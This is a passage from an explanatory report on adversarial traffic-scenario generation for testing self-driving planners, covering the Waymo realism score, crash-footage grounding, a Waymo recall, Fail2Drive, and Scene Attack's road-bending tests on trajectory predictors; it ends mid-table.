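| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest object, time-to-collision | 45 |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road edge, running a red light | 35 |

Waymo keeps the weights in a configuration file, so the ones in the table are inferred from results that Cui and colleagues published for SaFeR's traffic model before it attacked anyone. It scored 0.4798 for motion, 0.8254 for interaction and 0.8731 for the map, and

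0.20 × 0.4798 + 0.45 × 0.8254 + 0.35 × 0.8731 = 0.773,

which is its published total. The same weights reproduce, to within rounding, the totals of the four other models that they tested on Waymo data. The kinematic features, which are closest to what Safe-Sim's realism distance measures, therefore make up only a fifth of the score.

### What a high Waymo score means

The table shows some results from the 2023 competition, when the score had nine features and gave double weight to collisions and leaving the road.

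| Model | Collision score | Time-to-collision score | Off-road score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.000 | 0.734 | 0.287 | 0.155 |
| Constant velocity | 0.345 | 0.737 | 0.455 | 0.287 |
| MVTE, the winner | 0.893 | 0.832 | 0.908 | 0.645 |
| Copy of the recording | 1.000 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.722 |

Later totals are higher, but totals from different years are not comparable because Waymo has changed the score since 2023. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a rule-based simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) reports 0.7858 on the 2025 version for SMART-R1, which ranked first on the leaderboard at the time of submission. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there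 is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

Pei and colleagues trained SMART-R1, a next-token motion model, partly on the score itself, so its high score is weaker evidence of realism, for the same reason as NeuralNDE's matching crash rate. They first trained it to imitate recorded drivers, then used reinforcement learning to make simulations that scored above 0.77 more likely and those that scored below it less likely. They then added a second round of imitation, because training on a reward can make a model lose some of what it learned about how people drive.

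A model with a higher realism score can also be a worse driver. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares an imitation model, trained on 52 days of human driving, with policies that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. The imitation model scored highest, at 0.755 compared with about 0.725 for the best self-taught policies, but it collided more often and completed fewer tasks. A tester who needs bystander vehicles that don't crash by accident might prefer the self-taught policies.

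### Can ordinary driving be the standard for a crash?

The Waymo score works poorly for successful attacks. If the recording contains no crash and the attacker hits the ego vehicle in all 32 futures, both vehicles get zero for collisions, whether the attacker misjudged a gap, as real drivers do, or reversed down a motorway to reach the ego vehicle. Other features might distinguish these two cases, but the collision score, which has a large weight, does not.

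Time-to-collision, a measure of danger, hardly distinguishes good models from bad ones. In the 2023 results, a model that put all the road users in almost the same spot scored 0.734 for time-to-collision, compared with 0.832 for the winner. The gap is presumably small because most road users are not about to hit anything at most moments, so a model can score well without getting the dangerous moments right.

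In principle, the collision score rewards a model for matching the collision rate in the recordings, but recorded collisions are so rare that fewer is nearly always better. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports that the collision score mostly rises as the collision rate falls. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the Waymo data contains few examples of the worst real driving, and suggest adding more recorded close calls and collisions or generating difficult starting situations.

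The Waymo score is useful for checking a traffic model before an attack begins, which is how Cui and colleagues used it. SaFeR's total of 0.773 is good evidence that its model drives well when it takes its own probable moves, but it doesn't show how realistic an attacker is when it picks the most dangerous of 20 moves every half second. The natural comparison for such an attacker is with recordings of dangerous driving. Gong and colleagues compared Flow-VAE's scenes with real near misses, and RCG selects attacks by their resemblance to unsafe driving, including real crashes.

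Checking each scene can also find faults that an average hides. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, count the share of generated scenes that are physically and behaviourally valid. Only 32 per cent of scenes from their baseline diffusion model were valid, and correcting the paths during denoising raised this to 72 per cent. Such a check does not need a recording of a similar crash, but it depends on having the right rules.

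### The dispute over leaving the road

Collision and off-road rates are the simplest realism scores. Lower is usually better, but neither is enough alone. Montali and colleagues point out that a model can avoid all collisions by leaving every vehicle parked. In an attack, collisions with the ego vehicle are the goal, so only collisions among bystanders count against realism. Off-road rates also depend on the map, since many recorded vehicles in nuScenes were outside the annotated area. The rate for ordinary traffic on the same map is a better standard than zero.

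Researchers disagree about whether an attacker should lose points for leaving the road. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) calls collisions and road departures "unambiguous indicators of unrealistic driving" and gives them double weight, as the 2023 Waymo score did. SEAL also penalised attackers for leaving the road, but RCG does not, on the grounds that drivers often leave the road in real crashes. Three of SEAL's four researchers also worked on RCG, so the disagreement is partly a change of mind.

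The two sides describe different kinds of driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle leaves the road in one ordinary scene in 10,000 but in one crash in five. An off-road rate of 20 per cent would then be right for crashes but far too high for ordinary traffic. RCG's position is therefore sensible for attacks, though the evidence behind it is thin. Stoler and colleagues cite their collection of crash footage, but their labels cover manoeuvres such as braking and swerving, not leaving the road. They also left maps out of their model of driving behaviour because maps may be unreliable or missing for such videos. That would also make an off-road rate hard to calculate.

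Dropping the penalty altogether goes too far, because it treats all departures alike. Human drivers do swerve onto the verge to avoid a collision, but cutting across a pavement to reach the ego vehicle, as STRIVE's attacker sometimes does, is not human-like. Many of the extra departures in Safe-Sim's ablation were probably unrealistic in this way, since the attackers no longer had a term keeping them on their routes. A better score would penalise an attacker for leaving the road on its way to the conflict, but not for leaving it while trying to avoid a collision or after an impact.

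### Realistic but impossible to survive

None of these scores measures whether the ego vehicle could have avoided a collision. If a lorry hits the ego vehicle from behind at full speed while it is stationary, the scenario may be entirely realistic, but the planner could not have prevented the crash. Almost any planner can avoid a car weaving wildly 100 metres ahead by slowing down, even though that behaviour is unrealistic.

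Cui and colleagues' results show that scenes can differ greatly in solvability but score almost equally well on realism. Switching off SaFeR's feasibility rule made its Waymo scenes much harder for DiffusionPlanner to survive, yet the acceleration mismatch hardly changed, going from 0.499 to 0.501, and the speed mismatch rose only from 0.161 to 0.187.

A more realistic attack is not necessarily easier to survive. Applying STRIVE's full prior to the attacker made its behaviour far more ordinary but slightly lowered the share of solvable collisions. That drop may be due to chance, or it may be because a car that behaves normally until the last moment gives a planner less warning than one that has been driving strangely for several seconds.

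## Rare manoeuvres: what crash footage and real incidents reveal

Realism scores compare generated traffic with recordings, which lack most rare events. Suppose an event happens at random, on average once in 10,000 hours of driving. The probability that T hours of recordings contain no example of it is e^(−T/10,000). This is 86 per cent for 1,500 hours, the size first announced for nuPlan, and 94 per cent for the 574 hours of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Collectors would need about 30,000 hours for a 95 per cent chance of recording the event at least once, and a model would learn little from a single example.

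Such events matter more to a tester together than singly, because there are many kinds. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 unrelated kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 hours on average. Then 1,500 hours of recordings would lack about 860 of them, yet a car on the road would meet one of the 1,000 every ten hours on average. A large fleet would meet each kind repeatedly. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about ten million hours, enough to meet each kind about 1,000 times.

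### What people do before a crash

Crash footage can fill part of this gap. Stoler and colleagues used it in Real-world Crash Grounding (RCG), which changes how CAT and SEAL choose among their 32 candidate paths. They began with about 1,000 surveillance videos from TADS, a dataset for detecting road accidents. To get approximate trajectories, they used existing vision models to locate the road users in each frame, track them, estimate their distance from the camera and fit three-dimensional boxes around them.

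The researchers then checked the results by hand, discarding videos with poor tracking, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the crash, and keeping those in which people's reactions were visible. This left 144 crash scenarios with 385 trajectories. They labelled each manoeuvre as safe, neutral or unsafe by judging how it changed the danger. Some road users received more than one label.

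| Behaviour | Safe | Neutral | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manoeuvre | – | 40 | 83 |
| Braking | 142 | 7 | 14 |
| Swerving | 86 | 5 | 20 |
| Speeding up | 5 | – | – |
| Reversing | 1 | – | – |

Of the 117 unsafe labels, 83 (71 per cent) are for failing to react and none is for speeding up. Stoler and colleagues chose the videos partly for the reactions in them, so these proportions can't be taken as rates for crashes generally. That choice probably favours people who did react, so failing to react may be even more common in crashes generally. The "failing to react" label also covers different causes, since a distracted driver and one who deliberately runs a red light at a steady speed can look the same on video.

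Even so, the drivers described by the labels are very different from the attackers in STRIVE, Safe-Sim and SaFeR, which steer towards the ego vehicle. A driver who fails to react stays in lane at the same speed and does not follow the ego vehicle when it moves away. Once a planner has detected the danger, it should be able to escape such a driver more easily than a pursuer. The main difficulty is detecting the danger, because the planner has to stop predicting that the other driver will yield.

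Suppose a car approaches a give-way line at 15 m/s. An attentive driver who brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop, so until that point an attentive and a distracted driver may behave identically. The distracted driver reaches the line 2.5 seconds later, so a planner has only that long to detect that the car isn't slowing down. The distracted driver's acceleration stays at zero, so a histogram of accelerations would look normal. A tester can create this hazard without a search, by making a car hold its speed where it should yield. The Michigan group's later traffic model, in which drivers sometimes ignore a nearby vehicle, fits the footage better than a pursuing attacker does.

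A second source of crash data also suggests that pursuit is unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compares generated crashes with trajectories reconstructed from SHRP2, a large US study of everyday driving. Vehicles in the real crashes braked harder as the impact approached, whereas those in crashes generated by STRIVE and LD-Scene mostly accelerated into the conflict and showed little emergency response.

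Most people in the crashes in the surveillance footage tried to prevent the collision or soften it, and the footage contains 142 cases of safe braking. Most of those who made matters worse did so by failing to react. Braking before impact is therefore consistent with the finding that failing to react is common.

### How RCG uses the footage

RCG needs a way to measure how closely a candidate path resembles unsafe driving. A network reads a road user's whole path, together with the paths of nearby road users, and compresses it into 16 numbers, called an *embedding*. Stoler and colleagues first trained it on ordinary Waymo recordings, using automatic labels based on the difference

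d = (risk of the actual path) − (risk if the vehicle had kept its speed and lane).

The risk combines measures such as time-to-collision and the time gap to the vehicle in front. A large positive d is labelled unsafe, a large negative d safe, and anything in between neutral. Training pulls embeddings with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart.

The researchers set this rule's thresholds so that the three classes were about equal in size, which means that roughly a third of the recorded behaviour counts as unsafe. A driver who keeps the same speed and lane has a d of about zero, which counts as neutral. The automatic rule therefore cannot label failure to react as unsafe, although it is the most common unsafe behaviour in the footage. RCG's network can learn that it is unsafe only from the hand-labelled crashes.

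The researchers next trained a small added part of the network on the crash data and kept the rest fixed, because retraining the whole network made it memorise the few examples. This did little to separate the three classes. A simple classifier using the final embedding got 46.8 per cent of labels right on Waymo recordings, compared with 46.5 per cent before training on the crash data and about 33 per cent for guessing.

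To choose an attack, RCG places each of the 32 candidate paths in the ego vehicle's recent drives and keeps the six that come closest to the vehicle. It then picks the one whose embedding is nearest to known unsafe examples. The paper describes these examples as unsafe "base scenarios", a term it otherwise uses for scenes from trajectory datasets such as Waymo's. If the examples exclude the crash footage, the footage affects the choice only by having reshaped the embedding.

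RCG can only reselect from the 32 paths that DenseTNT, a model of ordinary driving, proposes. This limit probably matters little for a driver who fails to react, since carrying on at the same speed should often be among those paths, but it matters a great deal for a car that spins or comes the wrong way down a road. If none of the paths contains the manoeuvre, RCG cannot select it under any scoring, just as SaFeR cannot choose a move outside its list.

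In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the forecasting model itself. They train a small autoencoder only on risky driving, then adjust the forecasting model's weights until its output matches a chosen kind of risk in the autoencoder's latent space. This can produce motions the original model would not have proposed. However, the autoencoder describes each moment with only seven numbers for the relative positions, headings and speeds of two vehicles, so it cannot learn how the road or a third vehicle contributed to a crash.

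### What RCG's 9.2 per cent means

Stoler and colleagues trained driving policies against the reselected attacks and tested them in seven settings: ordinary recordings, difficult recordings, and five kinds of attack, including RCG's own two. The average gain in success rate over CAT and SEAL was 9.2 per cent in relative terms, or about 3.3 percentage points. The table gives averages over the seven settings.

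| Training | Success (%) | Crashes (%) | Leaving the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 36.1 | 39.0 | 24.9 |
| CAT | 36.8 | 28.5 | 34.7 |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4 | 28.6 | 31.0 |
| SEAL | 39.8 | 31.3 | 28.9 |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 |

RCG hardly changed the crash rates. Almost all of the gain came from policies leaving the road less often. Training against attacks seems to make a policy swerve too readily, and RCG's milder attacks reduce this side effect. In one example, a policy trained with SEAL overreacted to a merging car and hit another vehicle, while the one trained with RCG avoided both.

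The gain was also smaller on unaltered recordings, averaging 1.6 percentage points. Success rates on those recordings varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 11 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

The best evidence that the crash footage helps is that SEAL with RCG succeeded 42.8 per cent of the time with it and 38.4 per cent without it, slightly less than SEAL alone. So the 144 crashes measurably affected training, even though they barely changed how well the embedding separated the automatic labels.

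### The pickup in Phoenix

Some hazards are too unusual to appear in ordinary recordings or a small crash collection. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes one from Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A truck was towing a pickup improperly, so that the pickup faced backwards and sat at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor.

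Waymo concluded that its software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because of the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. It updated its fleet between 20 December and 12 January, then filed a recall report with the US road safety regulator in February. Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024) reports that the recall affected about 444 vehicles and was the company's first.

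Two cars made the same mistake within minutes, which points to a repeatable fault. By the time of the recall, Waymo had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver. If its cars averaged 20 miles an hour and met one such tow in that distance, the rate would be about one per 500,000 hours. A dataset of 1,500 hours would then have a 99.7 per cent chance of containing no example. One event is a very weak basis for a rate, but the true rate would have to be far higher before such datasets could be expected to include an example.

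A learned traffic prior would probably assign an extremely low probability to the pickup's motion, because nearly all moving vehicles in the recordings travel in the direction they face. This is an inference, since Waymo does not report such a probability. The bicycle and unicycle models are stricter, because they tie direction of travel to heading. STRIVE, Safe-Sim and SaFeR rely on these models, so they presumably could not generate a pickup that moves at an angle to its heading, however small the penalty for unlikely behaviour.

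If so, the assumption that a vehicle moves in the direction it faces could both cause the planner to mispredict the vehicle's path and prevent the attacker from generating the test that would expose the error. A tester can script this hazard by hand now that it is known, but a search is meant to find hazards that nobody has thought to script.

### Hazards that do not move

Some hazards do not move. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on 17 new kinds of scenario in the CARLA simulator, using 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA scenario and the other changes one thing about it, so a drop in performance can be attributed to that change.

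Success rates were on average 22.8 per cent lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones. A rule-based driver with full knowledge of the scene succeeded on 97.0 per cent of familiar routes and 95.3 per cent of changed ones, so nearly all the changed routes were solvable.

Scores dropped most in scenarios that called for unfamiliar behaviour. In one, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, and the correct response was to stop and wait. The planner PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5 per cent of its score, which combines success with driving quality. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, so perception errors can't explain this failure. It is the kind of planner fault that adversarial tests are meant to find.

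The four strongest models also struggled with unfamiliar obstacles, scoring between 11 and 23 out of 100 when new objects stood in their lane. At a construction site, PlanT 2.0 scored 100 with traffic cones in place and 0 after the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to steer around cones rather than obstacles in general. All four models fell from about 100 to 0 when a wall blocked the road, but most of the walls carried a full-size picture of a road, which is a less realistic hazard.

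STRIVE, Safe-Sim and SaFeR could not create these blockages, because they only change how existing vehicles move. Their priors assign probabilities to motion in a given scene, so a truck already standing across the road gets a high probability of staying there. The truck's position is unusual, but the attack treats it as fixed.

Another scenario is closer to the crash footage. In CARLA's standard scenarios, emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way. When an ordinary car did the same, PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, a model that also produces descriptions in words, collided noticeably more often. Both appear to have learned that only emergency vehicles fail to yield, so a distracted driver who fails to yield at a junction could cause the same mistake.

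The size of these drops may not carry over to real roads. CARLA's standard scenarios repeat a small set of objects, so a model can easily learn the objects instead of the general rule. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. But most real datasets also contain few blocked roads, so models trained on them could have a milder form of the same fault.

### Unusual events from a language model

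A language model can propose events that are missing from driving data. AnchorDrive uses one to plan a collision and choose up to ten *anchors* for each vehicle, such as its position at the start of a lane change and just before impact. A diffusion model trained on motorway recordings then redraws the paths, guided by three penalties: for the squared distance between a path and its anchors, for bringing any vehicles other than the intended pair too close together, and for crossing the road boundaries.

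Jiang and colleagues compared scenarios with and without the redrawing:

| Measure | Language model only | After redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the attacker (%) | 91 | 86 |
| Scenarios that match the request (%) | 85 | 81 |
| Ego vehicle or attacker leaving the road (%) | 5 | 2 |
| Either vehicle hitting a bystander (%) | 6 | 0 |
| Realism distance | 2.43 | 1.15 |

The redrawing made events more normal, though most of the collisions remained. The penalties probably explain much of the fall in road departures and bystander collisions. None of them targets speed or acceleration directly, so the lower realism distance is better evidence that the driving data had an influence. The requests were for cut-ins, sudden braking and similar manoeuvres, which motorway recordings contain in milder form. In one example, the attacker strayed over a boundary during a lane change and the redrawing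 brought it back. This corrected a clumsy path, but the same step would probably also correct a driver who was supposed to drift off the road.

The diffusion model was trained on 16.5 hours of recordings at six motorway sites, so Jiang and colleagues could not test the effect on junctions, wrong-way drivers or anything as odd as the Phoenix pickup. More anchors would preserve more of an unusual event, but also more of the language model's unnatural jumps in speed.

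CrashSim, the system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, bases its simulated crashes on real ones. A model that interprets images and text picks a likely conflict in a nuScenes scene, and the system looks up a similar crash from SHRP2. It then guides a diffusion model to reproduce the relative motion and timing of that crash. Emergency responses took up 32 per cent of the sequence in real crashes, 22 per cent in CrashSim's and 12 per cent in CrashSim's without the lookup. The lookup therefore closed half of the gap between simulated and real crashes. The rest of the gap may remain because the diffusion model learned only from ordinary driving, though differences between the scenes could also contribute.

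### Simulated crashes as training data

Researchers can add dangerous scenes to a model's training data instead of guiding an ordinary model towards danger. For *Decoupled Diffusion Sparks Adaptive Scene Generation*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues simulated 540 hours of driving scenes, including cut-ins, sudden braking and collisions, to train their model, Nexus. Nexus gives each vehicle's state at each moment its own noise level. States with little noise act as goals, and the model fills in the rest. A tester can set up a collision by placing the attacker's goal on the ego vehicle's path.

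The 540 hours are more closely tied to ordinary driving than they appear. Zhou and colleagues created them by running CAT on nuPlan recordings, so the attackers could only follow paths that a model of ordinary driving had proposed. Only 36.9 per cent of the attempts produced valid collisions. The researchers then removed scenes with off-road driving, turns on the spot or sideways shifts. Most of these were probably simulation errors, but a rule against sideways motion might also exclude a case like the Phoenix pickup. When Nexus generates a scene, further guidance can pull vehicles towards the nearest lane.

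Adding the simulated scenes reduced Nexus's average displacement error from 1.44 to 1.32 metres and its collision rate from 2.52 to 1.92 per cent. Both figures come from ordinary nuPlan scenes, where fewer collisions are better. They show that the extra data did not harm ordinary driving, but they do not measure how well Nexus reproduces rare events. Zhou and colleagues offer examples of those.

*CrashDiffuser* (2026) uses the same approach for another diffusion model. Because public near-crash data with complete trajectories is scarce, it ran CAT on 1,314 Waymo scenes and trained on the 441 usable collisions. A model trained this way learns to imitate CAT's crashes and may generate them faster or with more control, but its training collisions provide no evidence about how real drivers crash. Flow-VAE's 500 mined near misses, by contrast, are real events.

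### General video models

Video from outside the driving industry covers far more unusual events than any driving dataset. Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Further training adapted it to produce the camera images and laser-scanner data that a Waymo car would receive.

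Waymo shows simulated encounters with an elephant, a tornado, a flooded street, a driver going off the road, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Several of these are the kinds of hazards that the models in *Fail2Drive* failed to handle. Engineers can request a scene in words, place road users themselves, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation.

In these examples at least, training on driving data has not made the strange objects and places look ordinary. The objects' motion is harder to assess. An elephant can look convincing but not respond to an approaching car as a real one would, and a convincing lorry might skid along the wrong path. Waymo publishes no measurements of how realistic the motion is, or of how often an event comes out milder than the engineer asked for.

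The model also serves a different purpose from the priors used in adversarial searches. Waymo describes ways to produce a chosen event, but no way to obtain the probability of a particular motion. An engineer could use the model to test a hazard that someone has named, and the converted dashcam videos add hazards that no one had to think of first. Searching for unknown failures would require a way to score what the model generates.

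### Testing a prior on real crashes

None of this establishes whether a learned traffic prior can produce crashes as they really happen. The direct test would give a model the seconds before a real crash that was not in its training data and measure whether it can generate what followed. The papers on STRIVE, Safe-Sim, SaFeR, Flow-VAE and NeuralNDE report no such test. Flow-VAE's comparison with held-out near misses comes closest, but it includes no collisions.

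*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test of this kind for video models, based on 100 recorded accidents involving the camera car. For each accident, the model receives the camera car's path and a single frame from about 2, 1.5, 1 or 0.5 seconds before the collision. It then has to generate what happens next without information about how other road users will move. The test also includes 150 control clips without collisions, 50 of them from the same accident dataset, to check whether the model has learned to add a crash to any footage in that style.

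The control is well designed, but if the camera car's path includes the moment of impact, the car's sudden stop could reveal that something happened. A stricter version would end the path before the driver reacted. The earliest starting points are also the most informative, since the crash may already be obvious from the frame half a second before impact.

Much of the difficulty in modelling rare trajectories is finding suitable data. *AccidentSim* (2025) reports that adding generated accident trajectories to the training data of two forecasting models improved their forecasts of both ordinary driving and held-out accidents. But the held-out accidents came from the same generator, so this result does not show how well the models would forecast real crashes. *Risk-Informed Diffusion Transformer for Long-Tail Trajectory Prediction in the Crash Scenario* (2025) uses trajectories extracted from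 crash scenes and finds the rarest ones harder to predict because they twist more. This suggests a prior is likely to do worst on emergency swerves.

Precise recordings of real crashes exist in small numbers. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes three years of drone recordings above a busy merge in Nanjing, which captured 55 sideswipes, 15 rear-end crashes and the motion of the surrounding vehicles. The study used them to predict crash risk, but they could also be used to test a traffic prior. The footage behind RCG is more varied but lacks the maps that most priors need. *TRACE* (2026) may avoid this problem because it rebuilds crashes in CARLA from US accident reports and takes the road network from OpenStreetMap. However, a language model helps estimate where the vehicles were, so the reconstructed paths are partly guesswork.

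With such data, a tester could check each kind of prior. For STRIVE, the tester would search for the latent vectors that best reproduce a crash and compare their likelihood with that of ordinary driving. For CAT, the tester would measure how far the real path lies from the nearest of the 32 candidates. For SaFeR, the tester would check whether each half-second move was among the 20 most probable. Even if 95 per cent of the moves in real crashes were, and each move were independent of the others, SaFeR could reproduce all 16 moves of an eight-second crash only 44 per cent of the time.

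## Scene Attack: traffic models on unfamiliar road layouts

Driving datasets cover few roads. Argoverse, a public dataset for forecasting vehicle motion, contains 290 km of lanes from parts of Pittsburgh and Miami. A car that drives well on those roads may still fail at a sharp bend or an unusual junction in another city.

STRIVE, Safe-Sim and SaFeR keep the recorded map, so they cannot find failures that only a different layout would cause. Changing the map removes this limit, but the traffic model learned from the original roads, and its vehicles may drive wrongly on new ones. Any crash this causes is an artefact of the simulation. As a hypothetical example, if a planner genuinely fails on 20 of 1,000 new layouts, and on another 100 a simulated car leaves its lane and hits the ego vehicle, five out of six crashes are artefacts.

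The best-known evidence that models trained on recorded traffic go wrong on new layouts comes from *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021). Its method, Scene Attack, bends the road in a recorded scene until a *predictor*, a model that forecasts a vehicle's path, forecasts one that leaves the road. The method doesn't involve a planner or try to cause a collision.

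### How Scene Attack bends a road

Scene Attack first rotates the scene so that the vehicle sits at the origin and faces along the x-axis. It then moves every point (x, y) of the road sideways to

(x, y + f(x − b)),

where f is zero for negative inputs and b is 5 metres. The road behind the vehicle and the first five metres ahead keep their shape. Other vehicles shift along with the road under them.

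For a *smooth turn*, f(s) = α₂s^α₃ until s reaches α₁, after which the road runs straight. In the paper's example, with α₁ = 10, α₂ = 0.002 and α₃ = 3, the road moves 2 metres sideways over the first 10 metres and then continues at about 31 degrees to its original course. A *double turn* subtracts a second copy of this curve that starts later. If it starts 10 metres later, the road ends up parallel to its original course and 6 metres to one side. A *ripple* uses f(s) = γ₁(1 − cos 2πγ₂s), which in the example moves the road 12 metres to one side and back every 59 metres.

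A car can only take a bend so fast. Bahari and colleagues use the limit

v_max = √(μgR),

where R is the tightest radius on the altered road, g is gravity and μ, the friction coefficient, is 0.7. The smooth turn above has a tightest radius of about 12.7 metres, which gives 9.3 m/s, or 34 km/h. If the recorded vehicle approached faster than the limit, they slow down its past motion. To check that the results are drivable, they also ran a rule-based predictor that steers along the lane centre. It almost never left the road.

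Even so, the altered scenes are somewhat harsher than real bends. (These calculations are not from the paper.) Because the attack moves points only sideways, a 3.5-metre lane narrows to 3.0 metres where it runs at 31 degrees. The speed limit also allows cornering at 0.7 g, close to the grip of ordinary tyres. A driver who preferred to corner at 0.3 g would take the same bend at 6.1 m/s and would already be braking five metres before it. A car that approaches at the full limit with no sign of slowing therefore gives some reason to predict that it will have trouble with the bend.

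### What the 60 per cent means

For each scene, Bahari and colleagues tried up to 60 alterations and kept the one that put the largest share of the predicted path off the road. They attacked three predictors that were trained on Argoverse to forecast three seconds of motion from the previous two. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted point was off the road.

| Predictor | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of all three |
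|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| Rule-based | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's headline result is that more than 60 per cent of scenes can be altered to make predictors fail. This is a worst-case figure because it counts a scene if any of the alterations worked, so the chance of failure on a randomly chosen bend is lower. The failure rate also depends a good deal on how sharp the bend is. At a ninth of the full strength, LaneGCN failed in only 8 per cent of scenes.

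Different networks share this weakness. Scenes that made LaneGCN fail also made WIMP fail in 61 per cent of cases and DATF in 82 per cent, about as often as scenes designed specifically for those two models.

Bahari and colleagues then looked for real roads like the ones they had generated. They cut 20,000 map squares, each 200 metres across, from OpenStreetMap for each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. LaneGCN's map encoder compressed every square into 128 numbers, and for each generated scene they retrieved the ten squares with the most similar numbers. LaneGCN predicted that vehicles would leave the road at several of the retrieved locations, including South Street in New York.

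This is good evidence that such roads exist, but the paper gives examples without a failure rate, so it shows little about how common they are. The retrieval also relied on the attacked network's map encoder, which may encode two quite different roads similarly.

### Why the predictors drive straight on

In most recordings, a vehicle's past motion is enough to forecast the next few seconds, so a network can score well while making little use of the map. Bahari and colleagues suspect that this happened. *Stay on Track* (Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues, 2023) compares LaneGCN with a formula that does not use the map and predicts that every car will go straight ahead at a fixed acceleration. On double turns, the probability of leaving the road was 57.6 per cent for the formula and 63.9 per cent for LaneGCN. On ripples, the two were nearly equal. LaneGCN did clearly better only on single turns,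 at 38.2 per cent against 58.2 per cent for the formula.

When Hallgarten and colleagues retrained LaneGCN without past motion, the off-road probability on double turns rose to 68.6 per cent, so reliance on past motion cannot fully explain the problem. The training data may contain too few bends that begin just ahead of a car for the network to learn how to handle them.

Changing the coordinates did help. Hallgarten and colleagues described every position by its distance along a lane's centre line and its offset to one side, a system called a *Frenet frame*. A bent lane is straight in these coordinates, so a forecast that goes straight ahead in them follows the bend. They ran the predictor once for each lane that the vehicle might take and converted the results back. LaneGCN's off-road probability on double turns fell from 63.9 to 3.5 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered roads fell slightly, with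 the average error of the best of six forecasts rising from 0.65 to 0.74 metres.

Further training on a mixture of original and altered scenes achieved much less. When Bahari and colleagues tried this with LaneGCN, its failure rate fell only from 66 to 46 per cent, while its accuracy stayed the same.

### Newer predictors

LaneGCN dates from 2020, so its failure rate may not apply to newer predictors. They still have the same weakness, though, unless their designers address it.

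Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, attacked two newer networks, Wayformer and AutoBots. They scored each predicted path by adding up how far its points strayed beyond the drivable area or too close to its edge. On Argoverse 2, altering the roads raised this score from 0.68 to 4.16 for Wayformer and from 0.30 to 1.19 for AutoBots. Penalising off-road forecasts during training lowered Wayformer's score on the altered roads to 1.69, about two and a half times its original score on unaltered roads.

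Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, ran the attack on 100 Argoverse 2 scenes. With HPTR, a transformer-based predictor, 66 per cent of trajectories left the road, compared with 1.0 per cent for their own version of HPTR. The match with LaneGCN's 66 per cent is a coincidence, since the forecasts here cover six seconds instead of three. HPTR's figure, like LaneGCN's, appears to be a worst case. It can't be an average over the separate kinds of bend, because their rates were all lower, at 29.5, 51.5 and 61.0 per cent.

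Their version keeps to the road largely by construction. For each direction the vehicle could legally take, an algorithm extracts the left and right boundaries from the map. At each point along the way, the network chooses only a weight w between 0 and 1, and the path goes through

w × (left boundary) + (1 − w) × (right boundary),

which always lies between the two. The network also chooses accelerations, and a steering formula turns the path into a drivable trajectory. The few remaining departures came from smoothing the boundaries.

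Used as a traffic prior, this design would impose a hard restriction. It would stop simulated cars from running off unfamiliar bends, but also from swerving onto the verge to avoid a crash. A tester who wanted such swerves would have to add them separately.

### Path Diffuser and generated traffic

An adversarial test needs a model that generates traffic, rather than a predictor that forecasts one vehicle from its past. In *Path Diffuser*, Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) tested a model of this kind on Scene Attack's bends. Path Diffuser is a diffusion model that takes a map and the number of vehicles, places the vehicles, and generates six seconds of motion for each without using any past motion.

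The method uses lane coordinates to propose candidate paths. For every lane near a vehicle's starting point, it combines several constant speeds with several sideways offsets, then converts the results into ordinary coordinates. The denoising network receives these candidates as input. In the tests on bent roads, guidance also pulled each path towards the nearest candidate.

The table shows how far vehicles were from the lane centre after six seconds. The baseline is a diffusion model adapted from a forecasting method. For the first row, Lee and colleagues bent the recorded paths along with the road.

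| Traffic | Original roads (m) | Bent roads (m) | Off-road rate on bent roads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
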